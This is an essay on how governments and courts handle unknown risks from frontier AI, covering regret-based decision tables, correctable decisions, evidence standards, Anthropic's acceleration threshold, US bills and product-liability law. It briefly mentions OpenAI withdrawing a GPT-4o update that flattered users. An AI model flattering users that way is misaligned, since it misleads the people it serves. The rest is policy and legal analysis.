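| Proceed | 100 (90) | 0 (0) | 90 |
| Pause | 10 (0) | 40 (40) | 40 |
| Staged release | 30 (20) | 12 (12) | 20 |

If the hazard is real, pausing is best, with a loss of 10. Proceeding leads to a loss of 100, so its regret is 100 − 10 = 90. If the hazard is not real, proceeding leads to no loss and pausing has a regret of 40. Staged release is never the best choice in hindsight, but its largest regret is 20, the smallest of the three, so Savage's rule selects it.

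The government would not need this rule if it knew the probability *p* that the hazard is real. It could then compare average losses:

- Proceed: 100*p*
- Pause: 10*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 30*p*
- Staged release: 30*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 + 18*p*

Staged release has the lowest average loss when *p* is between about 15% and 58%, so a rough estimate of *p* would be enough to support it.

Now suppose an adviser thinks of an outcome that was not on the list. During the staged release, someone steals the model and does irreversible harm before the government can react. The losses are 100 for proceeding, 10 for a pause and 95 for a staged release.

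| | Hazard is real | Hazard is not real | Irreversible harm during staging | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 (90) | 0 (0) | 100 (90) | 90 |
| Pause | 10 (0) | 40 (40) | 10 (0) | 40 |
| Staged release | 30 (20) | 12 (12) | 95 (85) | 85 |

Pausing is now the best option under the rule, with a largest regret of 40 against 85 for staged release, although none of the original figures has changed. Another adviser could change the result again by adding a scenario in which a pandemic breaks out that the new model would have helped to stop, with losses of 0 for proceeding, 150 for pausing and 95 for staged release. The largest regrets would then be 90 for proceeding, 150 for pausing and 95 for staged release, making proceeding the best option.

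Under ignorance, the list of outcomes determines the answer, so the people who draw up the list have great influence over the decision. They can change it without falsifying any numbers by leaving out the theft or the pandemic, and they may do so simply because they did not think of it.

A fair criticism of Savage's rule is that it gives a far-fetched outcome the same weight as a likely one. If the original hazard has a 20% chance of being real, staged release still has the lowest average loss unless the chance of a theft with irreversible harm exceeds about 16%. But a government can weight outcomes by likelihood only if it has thought of them and can give odds for them.

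Officials can still use the table to test a decision by asking people with different backgrounds to add outcomes and checking whether the preferred option still ranks first. They can also improve the option. If better security reduced the loss from a theft during staging from 95 to 45, the regret would fall to 35, and staged release would again beat a pause in the table with three outcomes.

### Choices that people can undo

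Wehling explains in his chapter in the Leopoldina volume that Collingridge considered a decision under ignorance rational only if people could quickly discover that it was wrong and correct it without great difficulty. Collingridge took the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. In his view, decision-makers should likewise look for signs of a mistake instead of assuming that all is well until somebody complains.

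This favours models that developers run on their own computers over models whose weights they publish. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, but a developer cannot withdraw published weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. However, outside researchers can study published weights freely, which makes some errors easier to find. Collingridge's two conditions, quick discovery and easy correction, can therefore conflict.

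A pause has a similar weakness. Legislators can lift it at any time, but they may never discover that it was a mistake, because nobody can see the medicine that a delayed model would have helped to find. If the pause had an end date, they would at least have to reconsider it.

Wehling praises Collingridge's approach but thinks it underestimates how hard it is to find errors in time if nobody knows when, where or in what form they will appear. His example is DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. The women's daughters had a higher risk of a rare vaginal cancer as young adults. It took a lucky accident for doctors to connect the cancer with a drug the mothers had taken some 20 years earlier.

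The European Union requires ten years of monitoring after it authorises a genetically modified crop. Wehling reads this as an admission that research before authorisation cannot find every harm. But he doubts whether monitors can recognise an effect they are not expecting, or link it to the crop before the damage is irreversible.

Matthias Gross, the sociologist who called risk a zombie category, and other researchers go further than Collingridge. They describe new technologies as "real-world experiments", in which people watch for surprises and keep revising both their plans and their idea of what they do not know. Wehling accepts this only where society can tolerate the surprises. Engineers learned from the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant that it was not sufficiently protected against a severe earthquake and tsunami, but the disaster did too much harm to be an acceptable way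 to learn this. Wehling therefore wants a public debate before any such large experiment, in which not going ahead is a real option.

The chemist Martin Scheringer and his colleagues proposed a way to judge a substance without knowing what harm it does, based on how long it remains in the environment and how far it spreads. They would not release a substance that scores high on both, because it has many chances to cause unforeseen and irreversible damage. This test would have ruled out CFCs from the start.

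Banning CFCs on the basis of this test would also have had a drawback, because they replaced poisonous refrigerants that sometimes leaked into people's homes and killed them. The test takes no account of such benefits, so it is better suited to deciding where to demand extra caution than to issuing bans.

Officials could apply a similar test to AI by asking how long a model will stay in circulation and how many people and systems it will reach. A popular model with published weights would score high on both counts. A model on its developer's own servers would be easier to withdraw, but less so once hospitals and banks relied on it. Officials could ask these questions without naming a harm and still meet the demand to be specific, which the questioner at the London meeting on genetically modified organisms could not.

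### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. His veto message contained both sides of the evidence dilemma. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do.

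Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It quotes the first international report's description of the dilemma and aims for evidence-based policy. Researchers were already arguing about what "evidence-based policy" should mean.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell value evidence but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Researchers can more easily document harms that are familiar and measurable, and companies choose what to disclose. A lack of evidence for a new kind of harm may therefore reflect how people collect evidence more than how dangerous the technology is. They add that industries have used the language of evidence to delay regulation before, citing tobacco around 1965 and fossil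 fuels around 1985.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding, rather than hype, should inform policy, and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Casper and his colleagues say that regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate risks, for example by requiring developers to register their models and report incidents. Bommasani and his colleagues favour more transparency and more testing before release. Casper and Bommasani both helped write the 2026 international report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among researchers, also calls on policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

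Disagreements about restricting advanced AI are mainly about what to do until the evidence arrives, so more data cannot fully settle them. Someone who thinks restrictions need solid evidence will let a model go on sale in the meantime, while someone who thinks the evidence tends to miss unfamiliar harms will be readier to hold it back.

The tobacco comparison supports only part of the case for acting early. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so governments that delayed were ignoring good evidence. The comparison shows that an industry can keep raising the standard of proof, but not how a government should treat a harm for which there is no evidence yet.

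Rules that produce evidence are the easiest to defend under either view, since they impose little burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Someone still has to decide what developers must report. A form with boxes for cyber attacks and biological weapons will collect little about other kinds of harm unless it also has a box for anything that surprised the staff.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

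The 2025 international report distinguished between rules that trigger precautions when new evidence of risk appears and rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety first. Anthropic's policy on AI that speeds up its own research falls between the two, because its threshold, a doubling of the pace, applies if the company observes or expects that speed-up.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes the filing, which attributes the decision to expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress rather than to observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its document on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one concerns a single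 model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

The estimated actual speed-up of 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) shows how much the burden of proof matters here.

| Rule | Number to compare with 2 | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if the evidence shows a doubling | 1.62 | No |
| Act on the best estimate | 1.88 | No |
| Act unless the evidence rules out a doubling | 2.28 | Yes |

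People who disagree about whether Anthropic crossed the line in November may therefore disagree about the rule, not the facts. The choice among these numbers matters less if the rule is based on expectations. If the estimate is 1.88 and rising, a company can expect to pass 2 without proving that it already has. Such a rule also suits a company that has admitted to noticing past accelerations only afterwards.

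The weakness of such a rule is that the company decides what it expects. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, almost four months before the announcement. After reading Anthropic's policy and METR's report on the company, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold "has already been crossed", as far as she can tell (quoted by Mowshowitz). An outside body with the power to decide when the threshold applies could shorten such delays, but it would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

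### Who would have to prove what in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They divide the burden of proof differently:

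| Proposal | What happens before release | Who mainly bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations assess developers, but there are no binding federal safety standards | The government, if it wants to stop a model |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company test the model, which must meet federal standards | The developer for harms that the standards cover, and the government for others |
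| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer needs approval | The developer |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to the argument for waiting. The July version, set out in *The Frontier Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, so an official who feared something nobody could have foreseen would have had no basis for an order. Trahan has since revised the bill.

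The SAFE AI Act shifts more of the burden to developers. Maloy, the Act's only Republican sponsor, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. The Act's tests would also apply before a company uses a model internally, when outsiders know least about it.

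Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, since developers can't release a model without approval. But a licence protects people only from the harms that examiners check for. If examiners approve every model that passes a fixed list of tests, the developer has to prove only that its model passes, and a harm the tests don't cover can go undetected as easily as it would under the other bills.

One clause of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI act without naming a harm. CAISI could make companies specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what they put into developing those models, and then keep to those limits. Like Scheringer's test for chemicals, the clause addresses a condition that makes surprises more likely, in this case the haste that Wynne identified.

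A speed limit would also be hard to set, because nobody knows which speed is slow enough. Officials would have to measure speed too, and for Anthropic alone, estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different plausible assumptions. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Anthropic continued at twice its earlier pace, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in three years.

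On 30 November, Amodei proposed a different way to slow development, in which developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He also wants assessments before training and a government power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A fixed wait would help uncover unexpected problems only if testers used the time to look for them.

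Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar consider all this insufficient and have announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Under a permanent ban, no evidence of safety could meet the burden of proof. The ban would make sense if the possible loss is unlimited and people will never learn to control such systems, but nobody has proved that this gap in knowledge is permanent.

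Laws that respond to one surprise can easily miss the next. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

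Whether any of these bills will pass is uncertain. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and may find some Republican support, but Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). An agreement he signed with company heads in September relies largely on voluntary measures, which leaves developers to decide how much to prove.

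### Attention and power

Critics complain that talk of unknown catastrophes distracts from harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions and fraud. Strauss and colleagues partly blame it for the neglect of research on medicine and misinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this complaint in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments are good evidence about news readers but weaker evidence about legislators and research funders, who have limited time and money to divide.

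Fear of the unknown can also increase the power of whoever promises protection. Large companies may benefit from expensive rules. A $5 million audit takes 0.01% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% from one that earns $50 million. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. A critic might answer that such rules would bankrupt only their smaller rivals.

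The proposals in Congress partly meet this objection. The duties in the original FRONTIER Act depended on a company's revenue and resources, and the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is itself dangerous, because it concentrates power and makes society depend on those few. They would rather make society resilient enough to absorb harms from many sources. Resilience also works against unforeseen harms, but only if people survive the first one and have time to recover.

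Governments may also gain power. Beck noted that critics who attack the state for failing to protect people can overlook how easily that failure becomes an argument for a more authoritarian state. Citizens can challenge an order by disputing the evidence for the danger it cites, but this is hardly possible when nobody has described the danger. The Commerce Department's unpublished letter to Anthropic is therefore a worrying precedent, even if the order itself was right.

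People who expect great benefits also make claims about the unknown. Wehling reports that environmental and consumer groups objected to debates about the "opportunities and risks" of nanotechnology because participants took the economic benefits for granted and gave little weight to signs of health and environmental dangers. The same can happen when a company talks about the diseases its future models will cure. A legislature that demands evidence of harm could reasonably demand evidence of benefit too.

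Wehling thinks that admitting ignorance can make decisions more democratic. If experts do not know what will happen, they have no special authority to decide which surprises others should put up with. Whether decisions become more democratic depends on who gets to take part. The advocacy group ARI criticised the July version of the FRONTIER Act because it would have overridden some state laws immediately and without an expiry date, while the market for outside assessments would have taken years to set up. Trahan's revision would keep state laws that offer stronger protection.

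## What liability law expects a developer to know

The bills in Congress concern what a developer must show before it releases a model, while liability law takes effect after a model has harmed someone. The injured person, or claimant, sues in civil court, and a defendant who loses must pay compensation. Most claims for injuries fall under tort law, which in the United States consists mainly of decisions by state judges and so varies by state. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law already covers AI developers, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

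Whether a defendant has to pay often depends on what it knew, such as whether a company knew that its chatbot recommends wrong drug doses to Portuguese speakers. Courts distinguish five standards, which the table lists from the most knowledge required to the least.

| Standard | What the claimant has to prove about the company's knowledge | How it might apply to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | It knew of the danger | Its testers had reported the wrong doses |
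| Wilful blindness | It thought the danger highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | A manager was almost sure the doses were wrong and forbade tests in Portuguese |
| Recklessness | It knew of a substantial and unjustified risk and went ahead | Staff knew that the model often made mistakes in untested languages, but released it anyway |
| Negligence | It did not know, but should have | Nobody thought of Portuguese, though a careful company would have |
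| Strict liability | Nothing | No test then available would have revealed the mistake |

A patient who sues over an injury usually needs to prove only negligence. The court treats a negligent company as knowing what a careful company would have found out, which lawyers call "constructive knowledge". If the patient can prove recklessness or actual knowledge, many courts can add punitive damages. Under strict liability, the company's knowledge is irrelevant, but the patient still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury.

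### Wilful blindness in court

Many criminal laws punish only people who act knowingly. Without a further rule, a courier who is nearly certain that a car contains drugs could escape conviction by never opening the boot. In the nineteenth century, English judges began treating such people as if they knew, and American judges followed.

The US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, text on FindLaw). The French company SEB had an American patent on a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong with no American patent markings and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't mention that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to companies that resold them in the United States.

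SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew its customers were infringing a patent. By eight votes to one, the justices held that wilful blindness would do, and that it has two requirements:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning that fact.

A lower court had ruled that deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough to make Pentalpha liable. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose, since a known risk may be small and a person can be indifferent without doing anything to stay ignorant. SEB still won. Pentalpha's chief executive held American patents and knew that products for overseas markets usually lack American markings. The justices could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to deny knowledge later.

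The legal test for wilful blindness is stricter than the everyday notion of wilful ignorance, which requires only a serious suspicion and a decision not to look. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its chatbot makes lonely teenagers more depressed, and drops a study because it fears the result. The developer is wilfully ignorant, but a court would probably not call it wilfully blind, because 20% is hardly the "high probability" that the test requires, though the developer could still be negligent.

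The test therefore matters mainly where a law requires knowledge, as many federal criminal statutes and the rule on inducing patent infringement do. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, objecting that someone who avoids a fact does not know it, and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover people who seem equally blameworthy. He also doubted that such people always are equally blameworthy, since blame may depend on why a person stayed ignorant. The reason matters, for example, when a developer declines to test whether its model can design a virus because success would create the design.

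### The asbestos makers' duty to test

In a negligence case, a court may have to decide how much a company should have found out. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, set a demanding standard in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, disabled him. He later developed a cancer that asbestos also causes, and he died before the trial. Borel had testified that he blew the dust out of his nostrils by the handful, and that he and his colleagues believed it dissolved in the lungs.

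The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. But a British doctor had described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924, and even an expert witness for the manufacturers agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s. The manufacturers relied on a 1945 survey of insulation workers in naval shipyards, which found only three cases and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. In 1965 researchers examined 1,522 insulation workers and found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience.

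The court held every manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries, test its own products, and do research in proportion to the danger. It may not wait for others to warn of the danger. No manufacturer in the case had ever tested what its products did to the workers who used them.

By this standard, the number of clean trials an AI developer needs depends on how much harm a failure could do. The ruling also limits the duty to warn to dangers the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen.

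The manufacturers also argued that the insulation contractors who bought the asbestos were responsible for warning the workers. The Fifth Circuit replied that having an intermediary does not by itself free a manufacturer from its duty to warn. A frontier developer that sells access to its model through another company might try the manufacturers' argument.

Nobody could determine which manufacturer's dust had made Borel ill, but he had worked with all their products. The court therefore let the jury find that each had contributed, and made each liable for full damages unless it could show what share of the harm it had caused. In Altenstadt, by contrast, the presence of three other glassworks emitting the same pollutants had counted in the polluter's favour.

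### Dangers that nobody could have known

Nine years later, asbestos manufacturers in New Jersey claimed that no one could have known of the danger when they sold their products. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that this was true and ruled that it made no difference. The workers had sued under strict liability, which depends on whether a product was safe, not on whether its maker was at fault.

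The manufacturers replied that requiring a warning about something unknowable is unreasonable, and that they could not have included the cost of an unknown hazard in their prices. The judges partly accepted the point about prices, but thought it fairer to spread the cost among all who make and buy products than to leave it with the sick workers.

The court also doubted that a risk could simply be called unknowable. What scientists know at a given time, known in law as the "state of the art", depends partly on how much an industry has spent on safety research. A jury would have to decide what researchers could have discovered in, say, 1940 if the manufacturers had spent a proper amount in the 1930s, and the judges doubted that any jury could do this. Their argument applies even more strongly to frontier AI, because the developers employ many of the researchers and control access to the models.

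Critics attacked the decision, and the same court soon restricted it in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because she took a tetracycline antibiotic as a small child, between 1960 and 1963. She said the drug was Declomycin, whose maker did not warn of this side effect until December 1963. The judges held that a manufacturer generally has to warn only of dangers it knew of or could have discovered from reasonably available information. They wrote that "a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing". The British committee chair who refused to warn the public about unknown unknowns had made much the same point.

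The New Jersey Supreme Court's decision still required manufacturers to prove that the information had been unavailable, because they are the experts and hold the data. Relevant information includes complaints from doctors and consumers as well as scientific papers. A manufacturer that learns of a danger after a sale may also have to warn existing customers.

Feldman won a new trial. Researchers had reported from 1956 that tetracyclines collected in the bones and teeth of laboratory animals, and in November 1962 the company had written to the US Food and Drug Administration to propose a warning. It had therefore known of the danger for about a year while it kept selling the drug without a warning.

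The judges confined the asbestos decision to its circumstances without overruling it. A federal court applying New Jersey law confirmed in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that asbestos manufacturers still could not defend themselves by saying the danger had been unknowable.

### Applying the cases to an untested AI model

Suppose an AI model injures someone in a way that its developer never tested for and never warned about. If a court treats the model as a product and finds that a warning would have prevented the injury, the three decisions suggest these results:

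| Why the developer did not know | *Borel* | *Beshada* | *Feldman* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ignored complaints that a cheap test would have confirmed | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| It missed published research that described the danger | Liable | Liable | Liable, unless it proves that it could not reasonably have obtained the research |
| No method then available could have revealed the danger | Not liable | Liable | Not liable, if it proves this |

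None of the decisions excuses a developer merely because it ran no tests. They disagree only about liability for unknowable dangers, where *Feldman* is closer than *Beshada* to the usual American rule.

The outcome also depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. A developer may say that nobody could have foreseen its model misreading one Portuguese abbreviation, and the patient will answer that anyone could have foreseen wrong doses. American courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours the patient, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges apply the concept flexibly. They also note that developers who publicly acknowledge that criminals could misuse their models make it easier to show that such misuse was foreseeable.

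In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI and Google go ahead. Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to Character.AI's chatbots, killed himself. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and accepted that releasing it could have created a foreseeable risk and therefore a duty of care. At that stage of a case a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide what the companies had known. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide that question.

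A Georgia court reached a different result the same month, in a case that was more about fault than foreseeability. ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host, who sued OpenAI for defamation. Walters argued in part that OpenAI was at fault for offering a system that it knew could make mistakes. The judge rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability, and ruled for OpenAI, which had warned users about errors. A developer is therefore not always negligent just because it knows its model can make mistakes. Walters might have done better with evidence of a particular fault that OpenAI could have corrected.

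### The European Union's new rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 directive on defective products with rules written with software in mind. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the directive first stated (*Corrigendum*, 2026). Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

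The directive counts software as a product, and its preamble says that AI developers should be treated as manufacturers, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

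A patient with the wrong dose would have trouble proving a defect, for two reasons that the directive addresses separately:

- **The company holds the evidence.** Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
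- **Nobody can explain the model.** If the patient has the records but still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, it is enough to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut either presumption with evidence. In Beck's terms, the directive changes the relations of definition, because ignorance about how a model works now harms the developer's case more than the patient's.

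Developers can still use the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The standard is objective. It depends on the most advanced knowledge that was accessible at the time, not on what the company itself knew or what its competitors usually test. In a 1997 case about the old directive, an adviser to the EU's highest court gave the example of a study by a researcher in Manchuria that appeared only in a local journal in Chinese, which a European manufacturer could hardly be blamed for missing.

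A developer cannot use this defence merely because nobody had run a suitable existing test. It has a stronger case if the danger appears only when millions of agents interact and nobody knows how to study such interactions. If one frontier developer discovers a fault common to all large models and keeps it secret, a smaller rival might argue that the knowledge was not accessible.

The knowledge relevant to the defence also includes what becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product. A company that runs a model on its own servers and can update it would therefore find it hard to rely on what scientists knew on the day of release. A company that sells a finished copy and gives up control has a better case for being judged by what was known on that day.

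Member states may also remove the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg removed it for all products, and Spain removed it for food and medicines. The new directive lets states keep such rules. They can also add new rules for particular types of product if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest, but they must notify the European Commission first. A developer could therefore be liable for a hazard in one country but not in another.

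The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, injured people there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Their courts can only interpret existing national law as closely to the directive as possible.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume a breach of duty if a company refused. The Commission abandoned it in 2025. The EU's new product rules give similar help to someone with a physical injury, but not to a job applicant who suspects that an AI system rejected her because of her sex. She has to rely on other EU rules and her country's own law.

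### Using voluntary standards to define reasonable care

In the United States, some scholars think existing law already requires more of developers than the developers assume. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, start from a 1932 case about tugboats. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court still blamed the owners for failing to equip themselves to learn of the danger, since a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

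Kierans and colleagues conclude from this case that a developer cannot defend itself by saying that its competitors are equally careless. They argue that courts could instead measure reasonable care by voluntary standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's guidance on generative AI suggests that companies prepare a plan to halt a system whose risks are unacceptable. Kierans and colleagues say that a company without such a plan may already be breaching its duty of care. They recommend that developers document their tests, safety decisions and any unexpected capabilities, partly because such records would help a careful company defend itself.

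The tugboat case supports the first step well, but the rest is less certain. NIST says that companies may apply its framework as they see fit, so a court could treat a missing plan as evidence of negligence but would not have to find the company negligent. The claimant would also have to show that a plan would have prevented the injury, which is difficult if nobody at the company noticed the danger. The paper's claim that many developers had no plan to halt relies on a source from 2024. Several developers have since published rules for withholding a dangerous model, so a dispute today would more likely be about whether a company followed its own rules.

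### Measuring what a company knows

A company's knowledge is spread among its staff and files, so courts need a rule for combining it. Under one approach, a company knows only what its directing minds know. Under a second, which an American appeals court adopted in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a court can add together what different employees know. If support staff knew of complaints in Portuguese and testers knew they had checked only English, the company would have known both facts under the second approach. Not all courts accept this approach, and those that do would still have to decide whether knowing both facts amounts to knowing that the doses were wrong.

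Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably it could find a fact using its staff, files and AI tools. Each way of searching gets a score:

score = (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 + *t*/*r*)

Here *e* is the chance of a wrong answer, *t* is the time the search takes, and *r* is a reference time that depends on the context. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available search. If that score is above a threshold, the company counts as having been able to know the fact.

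Suppose that *r* is one hour. An AI tool can search the company's complaints in six minutes with a 10% chance of error, so it scores 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82. Employees who read the same complaints need 40 hours and have a 5% chance of error, so they score 0.95 ÷ 41, or about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.7, a company that has the tool should have known of the danger, while a company without it could claim ignorance. Perrier would also treat a persistently low capacity to discover important risks as evidence of negligence, to prevent companies from benefiting from poor tools.

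The same measure applies to the other standards. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a reliable search and got the answer. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided a quick and reliable search, for example because a manager told staff to run no new checks before the next audit. It is reckless if it relied on a system that its own tests had shown to be unreliable.

Courts will probably have to consider how easily a company can now search its own logs with AI, and the idea captures this. But the evidence so far is a toy simulation with two invented companies and 62 documents, and somebody still has to choose the threshold and the reference time. With a reference time of one hour, a three-month safety study scores almost nothing even if it is sure to reveal the danger, yet *Borel* might require such a study. The score also does not measure whether anyone believed the danger was highly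 probable, and *Global-Tech* requires that belief for wilful blindness. Nobody can calculate the score for a danger until someone has thought to ask about that danger.

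## Whether liability and insurance encourage developers to investigate

A developer that never tested its model can still lose in court, as asbestos makers did. But the threat of a lawsuit does not always lead a company to test, because a test may reveal a danger that is expensive to fix, and an injured person's lawyer can show the results to a jury.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He still wants courts to hold careless developers liable, but concludes that liability will not work without regulation that applies before harm occurs.

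### How lawsuits can discourage testing

Companies that sell dangerous products have a commercial reason not to look for problems, because bad news drives customers away. Lawsuits add two more reasons. A claimant has to prove that the product caused the injury, and the company's own research may be the best evidence of that. The research may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead a jury to award punitive damages as well as compensation.

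In many American industries, regulators counteract the incentive not to test. They can order a carmaker to recall its cars, for example, or a chemical company to test a substance. AI developers face much less regulatory pressure of this kind, although state disclosure laws have begun to increase it. Ramakrishnan finds the problem especially worrying in AI because so few people outside the companies could do the research instead.

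Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful, holding that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. That is plausible if a developer's tests find nothing, or find a fault that the developer then repairs, but less plausible if the result is worrying and unclear. The developer must decide whether to test before it knows which result it will get.

Ramakrishnan's evidence comes mainly from lawsuits over toxic substances and other dangerous products. Nobody has measured how many AI safety tests lawyers have prevented, and frontier developers do publish some unflattering findings. The argument shows that liability gives developers an incentive not to investigate, but not how strong that incentive is.

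### A model of the decision

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hazard that would cause $1,000 million of harm. A test costs $5 million and always reveals the hazard if it exists, and a repair costs $300 million. A developer that found the hazard and did nothing would certainly have to pay for the harm, so it would make the repair. Testing and any repair therefore cost $5 million + 10% × $300 million = $35 million on average.

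If the developer does not test, its expected cost depends on how likely a court is to make it pay. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost is 10% × 20% × $1,000 million = $20 million, which is $15 million less than the expected $35 million cost of testing. For society as a whole, the expected cost is $100 million without testing and $35 million with it.

| Liability of a developer that did not test | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Does it test? |
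|---|---|---|---|
| Liable 20% of the time | $20 million | $35 million | No |
| Liable 50% of the time | $50 million | $35 million | Yes |
| Strictly liable, and able to pay in full | $100 million | $35 million | Yes |
| Strictly liable, but able to pay only $150 million | $15 million | $20 million | No |

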